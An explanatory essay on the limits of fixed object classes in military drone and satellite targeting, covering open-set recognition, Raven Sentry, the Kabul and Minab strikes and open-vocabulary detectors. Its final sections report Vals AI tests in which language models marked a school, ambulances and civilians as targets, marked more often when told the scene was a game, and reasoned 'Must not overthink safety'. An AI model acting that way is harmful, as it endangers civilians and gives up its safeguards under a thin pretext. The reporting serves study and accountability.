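Liu, Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Learning-Based Open-Set Classification of Unknown UAVs via RF Signal Semantics*, tried to automate more of the process for drones. They used public recordings of radio signals from 24 types, 18 of them known and 6 unknown. Their system rejects a signal if its Mahalanobis distance from the nearest known type exceeds a limit, which is three standard deviations above the average distance of that type's own signals from their centre. If that average is 4 and the standard deviation is 0.5, the limit is 5.5.

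Rejected signals go into a pool. When the pool is large enough, the software sorts it into clusters of similar signals and treats each suitable cluster as a new type of drone. The classifier then trains on the clusters together with a few stored signals from the known types.

| Stored signals per known type | Accuracy on known types (%) | Accuracy on new types (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 98.7 |
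| 5 | 100.0 | 98.1 |
| 10 | 100.0 | 98.5 |

Storing 90 signals, five for each of the 18 known types, was enough to prevent the forgetting. The clustering was less reliable. On average, about 92 percent of the signals in a cluster came from its most common type, but the software split two of the unknown types into two clusters each. Liu and colleagues attribute one of these splits to the drone's different activities, such as hovering and recording, which produce different signals. A unit using the software might therefore report two new types of enemy drone when there was only one.

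The system also isn't fully automatic. It keeps only clusters with high enough purity, the share of a cluster's signals that come from its most common true type. Calculating purity requires the true types, which a unit facing a new drone doesn't know. The test also used only one division into known and unknown types, so the perfect scores may not hold for other divisions.

### Which images to send to annotators

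Annotators' time limits all these methods. Active learning is meant to save some of that time by selecting the images likely to improve the classifier most, often the ones it is least certain about. Lyu and Beksi (2026), in *Energy-Based Open-Set Active Learning for Object Classification*, found that when a collection contains unknown classes, choosing images by uncertainty could be worse than choosing at random, because many of the uncertain images showed classes that the annotators didn't need.

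In one of Lyu and Beksi's tests, only 2 of the 10 classes in CIFAR-10 were known, and annotators received 1,500 images per round. With random selection, about 1,200 of the first 1,500 would have shown unknown classes. Their method first removes images with high energy, which probably show unknown classes. From the rest, it picks the images likely to be most useful for training the classifier on the known classes. It was more accurate than the earlier methods on three collections of small photographs and one of three-dimensional computer models, none of them military.

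This is useful for a developer who wants better results on tanks and trucks, but it would remove the supply robot from the annotators' queue. To find new classes, the developer would have to send annotators some of the high-energy images instead. Lyu and Beksi didn't test this. Many of those images would probably show sheds, wrecks or dusty trucks, and reviewing them would leave less time for improving the known classes.

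## Tactics and civilian activity that no object class describes

Retraining can add a class for the tracked supply robot, but it doesn't help an analyst who sees a correct label on every object and still can't tell what the people in the picture are doing.

### Two scenes with the same labels

Suppose a drone films two people carrying covered crates to a pickup outside a house at dusk. The detector labels them person (0.97), person (0.95) and vehicle (0.93). Those labels would fit either a family loading water because the local pump has failed or two fighters loading mortar shells.

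The labels "person, person, vehicle" are correct both times, so the detector's precision and recall are perfect. Open-set recognition rejects nothing because no unknown object is visible. Changing the threshold doesn't help because a fighter fits the class "person" as well as a father does.

A sharper camera might show what two people with a pickup have in their crates if the crates are open. If the crates are closed, the evidence is in what happens before and after, such as where the pickup came from and whether the people later set up a mortar in a field. A detector's labels describe single frames, whereas a tactic is a pattern across many frames. Four people and a truck could be a road crew, but they are an ambush if the people hide on both sides of a road, the truck blocks it and a convoy is on its way.

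Civilian protection also depends on conduct. Under international humanitarian law, which governs how wars are fought, civilians are protected from attack except while they take a direct part in the fighting. The correct classification of a man can therefore change between morning and afternoon, although he looks the same. If the two scenes at the pickup look identical on video, a classifier can't tell them apart from the video alone, as with the tanks under netting.

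### Activity classifiers

Some software analyzes sequences of frames. A tracker links the boxes around an object in successive frames into a track, which records where the object was at each moment. An activity classifier takes a short clip or a group of tracks and picks an activity from a list, such as walking, digging or loading a vehicle. Developers can train it much as they train an object classifier, on clips that people have labelled.

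A classifier that labels activities can report "loading a vehicle", but that label fits men loading water into a pickup as well as men loading weapons. Developers could split the class into "loading water" and "loading weapons", but annotators would then need to know what was in the crates. They might learn that only from later events, such as a mortar attack launched from where the pickup stopped. If the contents are never visible, the classifier can learn only what tends to accompany each activity in the training clips, perhaps the hour or the number of men. It could then mistake three grown brothers fetching water after dark for fighters.

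The list of activities is also fixed, like a list of objects. A classifier may label a family filling sandbags against a flood as "building a fighting position" if that is the nearest class, and there are no labelled clips of a tactic that nobody has used before.

Even a classifier that never errs can leave the analyst with most of the work of separating military from civilian activity. If 5,000 households in a district each load water once a day and five groups of fighters load weapons, the classifier will correctly report 5,005 loadings, of which about one in 1,000 is of military interest.

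### Raven Sentry and its warning indicators

Intelligence analysts have long watched for warning indicators, small events that tend to come before an attack. US and NATO forces in Afghanistan automated part of this work with a system called Raven Sentry, which used only unclassified data to predict attacks on district and provincial centres, the seats of local government. *Raven Sentry* (Spahr, 2024) describes the system; Spahr was chief of staff of the intelligence directorate that started the project.

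The team built it roughly as follows:

1. **Describe past attacks.** Analysts drew up templates of how insurgents attacked government centres. Some of the patterns went back to the war against the Soviet Union in the 1980s, and some modern attacks had taken place at the same spots and times of year, with identical weapons.
2. **Find examples.** Press reports identified historical attacks large enough for commercial satellites and social media to have recorded something.
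3. **Label what came before.** For each attack, analysts went back several weeks and looked for activity at places such as mosques, known meeting points and insurgent routes. They recorded locations in squares one kilometre across.
4. **Add background conditions.** Attacks were more likely when it was dry and above 40 degrees Fahrenheit (about 4 degrees Celsius), with less than 30 percent of the moon lit. These conditions raised or lowered the risk but could not indicate an attack by themselves.
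5. **Set a warning threshold.** The finished system monitored 17 commercial sources of geographic data along with news and other material. It usually took several anomalies together to push an area over the threshold.

In an invented version of the last step, movement along an old infiltration route might count 3 points, a market closing early 2 and a dark night 1, with a warning issued at 6 points, when all three occur together. Insurgents who drive in separately on the main highway over a week would score only the 1 point for the dark night. The system would not cover an attack on a convoy, because the team had limited it to government centres.

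The model included civilian activity only as evidence about insurgents. People who closed their market early or stayed away from the mosque might have heard that an attack was coming, but a market can also close for a funeral. Afghan partners supplied indicators that the American analysts had not recognised, so the list of categories depended on whom the team asked.

In October 2020, analysts judged that Raven Sentry had reached about 70 percent accuracy. During testing it had responded to more than 41 attacks in five violent provinces, usually with more than 48 hours' warning. This is rare public evidence from a system that an armed force used, and it suggests that software can detect some repeated tactics. The 70 percent is hard to interpret because Spahr doesn't define it or give the number of false alarms. He reports that the team accepted false positives, as designers of cancer screening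 do. One warning for Jalalabad covered 1 to 12 July. In a province where insurgents attack every two weeks, a 12-day warning would often come true by chance.

Spahr took part in the project and left his post in July 2020, before the system began running full-time that October. The Afghan government's collapse ended the experiment in August 2021, before it could show how well the system would work if insurgents changed their habits. Spahr expects adversaries to adapt, and recalls that Iraqi insurgents burned tyres to obscure the view from American aircraft. The team treated each warning as a reason to look at an area and checked the warning against other intelligence.

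### Learning what is normal from tracks

Anomaly detection seems to avoid the need for a list of labels. Developers give the software months of tracks, and it learns what usually happens on each stretch of road. It then reports departures from that pattern, so nobody has to describe an ambush in advance.

A simple version counts trucks. Suppose an average of m = 2 trucks use a back road each night, independently of one another. The chance of seeing n or more is:

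P(N ≥ n) = 1 − Σ e^(−m) m^k / k!, summed over k from 0 to n − 1

For eight trucks this gives a probability of 0.0011, or about one night in 900, so the software raises an alarm. An analyst who monitors 1,000 such roads would get about one of these alarms a night by chance.

The alarm means only that eight trucks are unusual for that road. When the harvest begins and the average rises to eight, the same rule triggers an alarm on more than half of all nights. A militia that moves two extra trucks at a time brings the count to four, which happens by chance one night in seven. If the militia was already using the road while the developers collected their data, its trucks are part of the average.

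An anomaly detector's "normal" category is also fixed, because past data define it. In war, people flee, markets move and families queue for water at odd hours, so civilians may produce most of the anomalies just when the software matters most. More elaborate models also use speed, direction and the places where vehicles stop. These data make the models more sensitive but don't show why someone stopped. Retraining on recent tracks removes false alarms caused by a harvest, but it also removes alarms about a militia's trucks if the militia drives them long enough for the trips to count as normal.

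### SAIL-ON's eight levels of novelty

DARPA's SAIL-ON programme (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty) tried to identify what can be new in the world besides objects. It set out to build systems that act appropriately in novel situations, according to *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (2023). The programme defined novelty as a situation that violates the assumptions in a system's model of the world, including its assumptions about other agents and their interactions, according to *NovPhy* (2023).

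A working group sorted novelties into eight levels. The military examples below are invented.

| Level | Example on a military road | Likely object labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Objects | A tracked supply robot | "Tank", or nothing |
| 2. Agents | A truck that drives itself | "Truck" |
| 3. Actions | Fighters lay mines from moving motorcycles | "Person", "bike" |
| 4. Relations | Military trucks park in a hospital courtyard instead of a depot | "Truck", "building" |
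| 5. Interactions | Two militias that used to fight start sharing fuel | "Person", "truck" |
| 6. Environments | A river freezes and vehicles can cross anywhere | "Truck" |
| 7. Goals | A unit that used to hold villages now attacks only to lure helicopters | "Person", "truck" |
| 8. Events | An earthquake sends thousands of people onto the roads | "Person", "vehicle" |

Only the robot in the first row needs a new object class. In the other rows, every label can be correct. SAIL-ON defines novelty as a violation of assumptions, and an object detector has no assumptions about goals or alliances, so it can't register most of these examples as novel.

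The levels are not numbered in order of difficulty. *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments* (2023) calls "hierarchy" a historical name and reports that the levels were meant to be mutually exclusive. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023), which applies the levels to military scenarios, found that some novelties fit more than one level and assigned each to the level it fit best. It also considers a missile that flies 51 kilometres when the system's model gives a maximum of 50. The flight is technically novel but would probably make no difference, which is called nuisance novelty.

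The measured results from SAIL-ON are mostly about games. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) reports how one team's program played Monopoly in tests run by an independent, DARPA-funded evaluator. In each trial, the program played 100 games against three standard opponents, and partway through the evaluator introduced a change that lasted for the remaining games. The changes were new classes, changed attributes and changed representations, so the tests covered much less than the eight levels. Without any change, the program won 76 percent of its games.

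| Kind of change | Detection accuracy, easy / medium / hard (%) | Best competitor's detection accuracy (%) | Games won by the program (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New class | 40 / 47 / 48 | 20 / 20 / 24 | 71 / 65 / 29 |
| Changed attribute | 90 / 90 / 75 | 80 / 90 / 20 | 70 / 94 / 62 |
| Changed representation | 52 / 32 / 32 | 3 / 13 / 20 | 75 / 78 / 82 |

How well the program detected a change had little to do with how well it coped. Its detection accuracy was only 32 percent for the hard changes in representation, yet it won more often than usual in those games, so missing the changes apparently did it little harm. It was better at detecting the hard new classes but won only 29 percent of those games. Changes are much easier to notice in Monopoly, which has written rules and a board that every player can see, than on a road at dusk.

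### Classes for protected people and places

Scholz and Galliott (2020), in *The Case for Ethical AI in the Military*, propose a different use of fixed classes. Their "minimally-just AI" would recognise what a weapon must not attack, such as the red cross and red crescent emblems, hospitals and people who are surrendering. It would stop the attack if it detected any of these. People would still decide whom to attack.

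Recognizing protective emblems suits a closed list better than most military tasks do. Governments designed the emblems to be distinctive, the law already defines them, and testers can photograph them in every kind of weather. The two kinds of error also have very different consequences. A false "hospital" label might waste a missile or spare a real target for a day, whereas missing a real hospital could kill everyone in a ward. Developers can therefore set a low threshold for the label and accept many false alarms.

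A protective emblem may cover too few pixels in a satellite image to recognize, or smoke or rubble may hide it. Fighters can also misuse emblems, although doing so to attack an enemy is a war crime. Surrender has no single appearance. A white flag is easy to describe, but a wounded man lying still beside his rifle may look much like a fighter waiting in ambush.

The bigger objection is that most civilians carry no emblem. The family loading water has none, and an ordinary school has nothing comparable to a hospital's. A classifier of protected things can give an operator a reason to stop, but the lack of a warning doesn't justify firing. An operator who has watched the software block several bad strikes could start to treat no warning as clearance, which would leave the family worse off than without the software.

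Adding a "civilian" class would not solve the problem, because annotators would have to decide who in the training video was a civilian, usually without knowing. The classifier would learn whatever they went by, such as clothing, sex or age. In its 2025 report on bias in military AI, SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, warns that bias can lead users to mistake civilians for lawful targets and so undermine their compliance with humanitarian law. Training data might leave out wheelchair users, for example, or show men of a certain age mainly as fighters.

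More varied data would reduce such errors, but *Known Unknowns* (2021), a report by the UN's disarmament research institute UNIDIR, argues that the battlefield will always vary more than the data used to build and test a system. (The title refers to failures that people know will happen without knowing which ones, not to the unlabelled objects described earlier.) Both reports analyse risk and do not measure a fielded system's error rate. More varied images also cannot establish civilian status when it depends on something they don't show, such as the contents of a crate someone is carrying.

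### Errands in Kabul

People also sort what they see into categories they already have. On 29 August 2021, during the evacuation of Kabul, a US drone strike killed Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid group, and nine members of his family, seven of them children. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American troops and many more Afghans at the airport, and the military had intelligence that another attack might involve a white Toyota.

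Analysts followed Ahmadi's white Toyota for about eight hours. He picked up colleagues, stopped at his office and loaded containers, which the analysts took for explosives. The New York Times later reconstructed the day and found that he had been carrying water. The military first defended the strike, then acknowledged within three weeks that it was a mistake.

"Person" and "car" would have been correct labels throughout, and no public evidence shows that an object classifier caused the error. Ordinary errands fitted the analysts' category of a car bomber preparing an attack. In a review, the Air Force inspector general blamed errors in execution, confirmation bias and breakdowns in communication. Once the analysts suspected the driver, each new stop looked to them like part of the plot, although the stops also fitted a day of aid work.

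The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports that after Kabul, the Biden administration built up Pentagon teams to prevent harm to civilians. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later dismantled most of them.

### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The building stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. According to ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026), relaying the New York Times, the school was separated from the compound by a barrier and given its own entrance in 2016. By 2018, satellite images showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings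 on the ground.

A detector with the class "building" would have been right both before and after the site's use changed. The relevant category was in a targeting database, which still listed the site as a Guard facility. Published accounts agree that this information was out of date but disagree about AI's role in the strike.

In March, Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cited former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign, who blamed the people who compile target lists. He argued that AI would probably not have made the error. The compound had likely been on a list built up over decades. People would have checked it again in the last day or two, and if they had noticed an anomaly, they would commonly have asked for computer-vision software to compare satellite images over time. It is unclear whether anyone did.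 The weakness of this procedure is that people use the software best suited to spotting a new wall only after they have already noticed an anomaly.

Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation gave the Los Angeles Times a different account in September, describing a chain of failures that included the old intelligence, the rush to finalise targets and too much reliance on the AI in the Maven Smart System. Some staff at Central Command, which carried out the strike, expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent information, though the officials didn't know why they expected this. Preparing proposed target lists, which used to take hours, took several minutes in Maven. Central Command's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from any such team reviewed the site.

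Albergotti and the officials are partly answering different questions. His sources deny that AI chose the school by mistake, while the officials say people trusted software to perform a check it may never have been designed for. The officials' account deserves more weight because it comes from people closer to the investigation and appeared six months later, but these sources are also unnamed. Palantir says that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. None of these accounts describes an object classifier mislabeling the school.

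Albergotti reports that officials failed to recognise subtle changes in the images. But according to the Los Angeles Times, one analyst had detected the changes as early as 2019 and noted them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.

A UN fact-finding mission has published the only official finding on responsibility. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports that the mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime. The mission concluded that the United States acted recklessly by failing to verify the target, and it found no evidence of military use of the school. It also reported that the United States relied on intelligence that a senior commander was there, a detail missing from the other accounts. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard of proof than a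 criminal court requires.

The Pentagon opened a formal command investigation in March, as Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) reported, but hasn't published its findings. In October, unnamed sources said officials intended to hold the report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

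The case is probably the best argument for protected classes, because the school's pitch and play markings were visible from space. The Functional Map of the World has classes for both military facilities and educational institutions, and software that checked every proposed target for signs of a school might have flagged this one. Palantir has since added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies and for reasons to disqualify the target. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the function had already caught some anomalies, but did not say how many it had missed.

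## Whether detectors prompted with words remove the limit

Developers have to collect pictures, label them and retrain an ordinary detector to add "supply robot" to its label set. An open-vocabulary detector searches for whatever classes a user names, so an analyst can type "tracked robot" and get bounding boxes within seconds. This removes most of the delay in adding a class, but someone still has to think of the class.

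### Matching a region with a phrase

Open-vocabulary detectors build on vision-language models, which developers train on huge numbers of captioned images from the internet. One network turns an image into a vector, a list of numbers, and a second network does the same for text. Training moves the vectors of an image and its caption closer together and those of mismatched pairs further apart. The vector for a picture of a tank therefore ends up close to the vector for the phrase "a photo of a tank", even if no annotator drew a box around a tank.

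A typical detector then works as follows:

1. It picks out candidate regions, much as Faster R-CNN does.
2. The image network turns each region into a vector, e.
3. The text network turns each phrase from the user into a vector, q. Many designs first put the phrase into several short sentences, such as "a photo of a tank" and "a picture of a tank".
4. The software scores every pair of region and phrase, often by cosine similarity:
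 cos(e, q) = (e · q) / (|e| |q|)
 The score is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.
5. It gives the region the phrase with the highest score, and draws a box if that score is above a threshold.

Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose a region's vector is (3, 4) and the vector for "tank" is (4, 3). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products gives 24. Both vectors have a length of 5, so dividing by the product of their lengths gives a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96. If the vector for "truck" is (5, 0), its similarity to the region is 15/25, or 0.60, so the region gets the label "tank".

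A new phrase changes only step 3. The networks' weights stay the same, so the detector can't lose its ability to recognize old classes the way a retrained one can.

### The typed list is a label set

The table shows invented similarity scores for four regions in a drone frame, with a threshold of 0.25. The analyst first types "tank", "truck" and "person", and later adds "tracked robot".

| Region | "tank" | "truck" | "person" | Label from three phrases | "tracked robot" | Label from four phrases |
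|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.12 | Tank | 0.24 | Tank |
| Pickup | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.14 | Truck | 0.17 | Truck |
| Supply robot | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.11 | Tank | 0.33 | Tracked robot |
| Radar mast | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.13 | No box | 0.15 | No box |

With three phrases, the detector makes the same two errors as an ordinary one. It calls the robot a tank and misses the radar mast. Adding the fourth phrase corrects the robot's label without retraining, which is an advantage, but the detector will still miss the mast until someone adds a phrase for it.

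*Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues, 2024) redefines an unknown object for vision-language models as one outside the list of phrases the model is given, even if the training data included thousands of pictures of it.

The usual tests of open-vocabulary detection check whether a detector can find classes for which it had no labelled boxes. The testers put the names of those classes on the list first, so the tests don't measure how the detector handles objects that aren't on the list. Typing "person" also can't make up for the lack of detail in a satellite picture where a person spans two pixels.

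Some products that accept words, such as Microsoft's FMV Grounding, still have a fixed label set.

### Photographs with the right phrase missing

Miller and colleagues tested the model on each photograph twice. In the first run, the list contained the name of every class in the dataset. In the second, they removed the names of the classes shown in the photograph, so any label the model gave was an open-set error.

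Six classifiers labelled 50,000 ImageNet photographs in two runs. The best known, CLIP, labelled 31,023 correctly in the first run. In the second, the correct label was missing from the list and CLIP could not answer "none of these", so it made 50,000 errors. Its scores separated the first run's correct labels from the second run's errors badly. With a softmax threshold low enough to keep 95 percent of the correct labels, 46 percent of the labels that passed were correct, compared with 38 percent with no threshold. A threshold strict enough to make 95 percent of the passing labels correct kept only about 1,050 of the 31,023, or 3 percent. The best classifier, LanguageBind, kept 11 percent of its correct labels at that level.

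For most of the classifiers, softmax scores separated errors from correct labels better than raw similarities did, even though softmax discards information about how well an image fits the list as a whole. Miller and colleagues take the result to mean that raw similarity isn't the best sign of an open-set error in these models.

Seven detectors had the same trouble with 4,952 COCO photographs. At a threshold that kept 95 percent of the correct detections, between 6 and 22 percent of the boxes were correct, depending on the detector. The raw error counts, which reach 1,485,600, are misleading because Miller and colleagues counted every box, however low its score, and an analyst's display would hide most of them. The highest count is exactly 300 boxes per photograph, and two other detectors produced exactly 100, so these detectors seem to have output a fixed number of boxes for each photograph.

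The test is also harsh because unlisted objects are as common in it as listed ones. On a road where one vehicle in 100 is unlisted, a much larger share of the labels would be correct, but each unlisted vehicle would be just as likely to be mislabeled.

### Adding phrases for "none of these"

An obvious remedy is to add entries to the list that unknown objects can match. Miller and colleagues added such "negative" entries and rejected any region that matched one of them best. Some entries were random strings of letters, such as "braxl", and others were random vectors that corresponded to no text.

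For ImageBind, one of the classifiers, adding 2,500 random words reduced open-set errors from 50,000 to 22,872. It also reduced accuracy on listed classes from 76.8 to 68.4 percent, because about 4,000 photographs that ImageBind had labelled correctly now matched one of the random words better than the correct label.

The detectors responded in very different ways:

| Detector | Entries added | Open-set errors, before and after | Correct detections, before and after | mAP, before and after (%) |
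|---|---|---|---|---|
| OV-DETR | 100 random words | 1,485,600 / 239,118 | 15,818 / 13,433 | 43.0 / 40.1 |
| ViLD | 100 random words | 1,485,600 / 1,088,725 | 16,011 / 15,772 | 46.4 / 47.3 |
| VLDet | 5 random vectors | 112,954 / 1,382 | 14,751 / 8,464 | 40.6 / 25.8 |
| Detic | 100 random vectors | 495,200 / 0 | 14,670 / 371 | 39.1 / 0.7 |

Detic made no errors with 100 random vectors because it had almost stopped detecting anything. VLDet lost 43 percent of its correct detections. OV-DETR had the best balance between reducing errors and keeping correct detections, but at a threshold that kept 95 percent of its remaining correct detections, almost three-quarters of its boxes were still wrong. Miller and colleagues found few common design features that could explain the differences, so a developer would have to test each detector separately.

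Adding real words to the label list doesn't solve the problem either. When Miller and colleagues added names of related things to the ImageNet list, the classifiers got worse both at naming listed objects and at separating them from unlisted ones. An analyst who tries to cover everything by typing "bulldozer", "excavator", "combine harvester" and 500 other machines adds 503 wrong names that the detector could give a real tank.

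These models are now several generations old, so the percentages don't describe current ones. A newer model may give an unlisted robot a lower score for "tank", but better vectors don't remove the dependence on the list, which comes from the matching step.

### Models that describe a scene freely

A multimodal model, which is a language model that also takes images as input, does not need a list of object names. It converts the image into vectors, processes them together with the user's question and produces an answer a word or part of a word at a time. When asked what is on the road, it could answer "a small tracked vehicle with crates on top, no driver visible", which is better than "tank" or "unknown", even though nobody had mentioned robots.

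A working system can easily lose the freedom to name things outside a fixed list. *OSDA* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that finds and names types of land cover in satellite images, such as cropland or water. A segmentation model, adapted to overhead images using outlines without class names, first outlines regions without naming them. A multimodal model then names and describes each region. However, its prompt draws on the main categories of a Chinese land-use standard, and the model picks one of these before choosing a more specific type. It can give an unfamiliar kind of site a new description, but only within an existing main category.

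The designers have good reason to do this, since a map needs consistent categories. If three frames are labeled "small tracked vehicle", "unmanned carrier" and "robot mule", the software has to determine whether the labels refer to one kind of object or three.

Free descriptions are also harder to score than boxes. Chen and colleagues used another language model, ChatGPT-4o, to grade the answers for fluency and informativeness, and had remote-sensing specialists check the accuracy of the names on a sample. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026), an article on the international law blog Opinio Juris, points out that language models can present invented information with confidence. The human check matters more because a model could invent a missile launcher and still get full marks for fluency.

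### The Vals AI tests of November 2026

The most recent evidence on military scenes comes from *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) by Vals AI, a San Francisco company that evaluates AI models. Vals AI tested 14 models from eight developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, according to EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026).

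For the first test, the researchers built a 3D battlefield set in eastern Ukraine, with armoured vehicles, soldiers, civilians, journalists, ambulances and medics. They saved images from almost 200 camera positions, simulating the views of three kinds of drone, and asked the models to mark military targets. According to Albeu's *Sistemet e inteligjencës artificiale do të godisnin shkollat, mjekët ndihmës dhe civilët*, an Albanian news report, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro marked at least one target in 79 percent of its responses to plain requests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in 71 percent and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 6 percent. When the researchers told the models that the scene was a game, Astra's figure rose to 92 percent.

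A response counts toward these rates if it marks anything, including a real armoured vehicle, so the rates don't measure how often models mark civilians. In NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing*, Opus 5.5 draws boxes around ambulances, medical staff and 14 civilians in a single scene, and several models mark soldiers who are surrendering. These examples show that current models make such choices, but not how often.

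Vals AI got firmer numbers from a test involving the school at Minab. It used real satellite images of the town from 2024 and 2025 and asked each model 32 times to identify military targets. The table lists seven of the models and the share of runs in which each marked the school.

| Model | Plain request (%) | Told it was a game (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69 | 72 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 41 | 44 |
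| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 34 | 47 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 31 | 28 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0 | 41 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0 | 34 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 | 28 |

With 32 runs, each run changes the rate by about 3 percentage points, so DeepSeek's fall from 31 to 28 percent is a difference of one run, too small to show a real change. If the runs were independent, Opus 5.5's true rate could be from about 51 to 82 percent, and a model that never marked the school could still have a true rate of up to 9 percent. The gap between Opus 5.5 and the OpenAI models on plain requests is far too large to be due to chance.

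### Recognising a school and choosing a target

The zeros in the table probably reflect restraint about marking targets more than an ability to identify schools, so the table shouldn't be read as a ranking of how well the models recognise a school. The game column supports this interpretation, because OpenAI's models had the same images in both columns and calling the exercise a game doesn't make a football pitch harder to see.

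Changes between versions also suggest that willingness matters a lot. NDTV reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, marked a target of any kind in 6 percent of its responses to the satellite images, while Opus 5.5 did so in 92 percent. Vals AI's researchers link the change to a new version of the document in which Anthropic sets out how its models should behave, which they say drops an earlier emphasis on peacefulness. The timing fits that explanation, but the two models also differ in many other ways that could have contributed.

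In another of Vals AI's tests, the models recognised what they saw and carried on. They reported whether people were visible in drone images, and after each positive report they received a picture of the same place after a strike. Kimi K3.1 Pro's written reasoning about one such picture includes "Humans visible lying ground" and "Must not overthink safety", followed by the answer "human below". A better image network wouldn't have changed that outcome. (NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*, a syndicated Bloomberg story, describes the phrase about safety as part of the researchers' prompts, but Vals AI prints it as the model's reasoning.)

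None of this rules out a failure of recognition at Minab, where Opus 5.5 may have mistaken the school for part of the military compound next door. The request to mark military targets makes this hard to tell, because it only lets the model classify each building as a target or not. A mark on the school therefore doesn't show what kind of building the model took it for.

A tester could distinguish errors of recognition from errors of choice by showing the model the same image in a fresh conversation and asking only what the building is used for. If the model answers "barracks", it has failed to recognize the school. An answer of "a school" would place the error in the choice, if the model still marks the building when asked for targets. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) addresses errors of choice directly by measuring how often language models choose civilian and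 dual-use targets in simulated conflicts.

The companies' replies leave the question open. An Anthropic spokesperson told Bloomberg that the tests assess Claude's image recognition, not its competence in real military operations. Vals AI says it tested willingness to perform a narrow role in a weapons system and didn't specifically evaluate targeting accuracy. Vals AI's description fits the game results better, though the Minab images also involve recognition.

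Anthropic also called the outcomes "not acceptable", said the uses in the report clearly break its rules, and promised additional safeguards. OpenAI said it prohibits using its public models to facilitate violence, suspends accounts that break its policies, and is developing safeguards against misuse involving drones. Such safeguards could reduce every figure in the table to zero by blocking the requests, but they would not improve the models' ability to tell a school from a barracks.

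The tests used commercial models without the human checks of a real targeting process, and the Pentagon has access to versions that Vals AI couldn't test. The results are therefore evidence about what general-purpose models do when someone asks for targets, but only indirect evidence about any fielded system.

### Quick new classes, harder testing

Word prompts help most in searches for rare objects. Suppose a unit has stored 10,000 regions from a day of video and wants to find supply robots. The software can rank all 10,000 by their similarity to "tracked robot", and an analyst who spends 10 seconds on each of the top 50 will finish in about eight minutes. The unit doesn't need to set a threshold, and false matches take little of the analyst's time as long as the real robots rank near the top. If the stored vectors are still available, the unit can search last month's video in the same way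 without processing the images again.

Multimodal models may add expert skill as well as speed. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (September 2026) reported that models could do some military and intelligence tasks that previously only scarce, highly trained experts could do.

The search works less well for equipment so new that no caption has named it. The prompt "tracked robot" has a fair chance of finding a new robot because it describes what the robot looks like, but a factory designation that first appeared last week probably won't find it.

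Testing gets harder because every list of phrases is in effect a new classifier. Testers can check 38 fixed classes one by one, but they can't check every phrase that an analyst might type, or every combination. Adding "armoured vehicle" to the list in the first table could cause the detector to give real tanks that label instead of "tank". A unit could avoid this problem by testing one list and forbidding changes to it, but it would then have a fixed label set again.

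Multimodal models can also give different answers to the same question. Opus 5.5 marked the school in 22 runs and left it unmarked in 10, though some of that variation may come from differences between the images. An ordinary detector normally draws the same boxes each time it processes the same frame, so its errors are much easier to reproduce and investigate. Long answers also take time to check. *Testing the Limits* (Opinio Juris, 2026) cites reports that some Israeli soldiers had only 20 seconds to validate a target, which is barely enough to read a paragraph and compare it with the picture.

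Large models are difficult to run on a drone. Chen and colleagues used two processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each for their segmentation model and two with 96 gigabytes each for the multimodal ones. The finished system would need less, because that hardware also handled the training, but the radar classifier described earlier ran on 2.25 watts. An open-vocabulary detector can be lighter than a multimodal model, because the software can calculate the vectors for its phrases before take-off.

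Vals AI also regards delays and limited onboard computing as obstacles to live targeting, according to UA.News' *Vals finds AI can label civilians as targets*, which summarises a TechCrunch report. Vals AI sees a more immediate risk in developers using a large model to label battlefield video in bulk and training a small detector on the results. The detector could run on a drone, and it would learn the large model's mistakes. If the large model marks ambulances as military targets, the detector will too, and it will learn to treat anything the large model leaves without a box as background.
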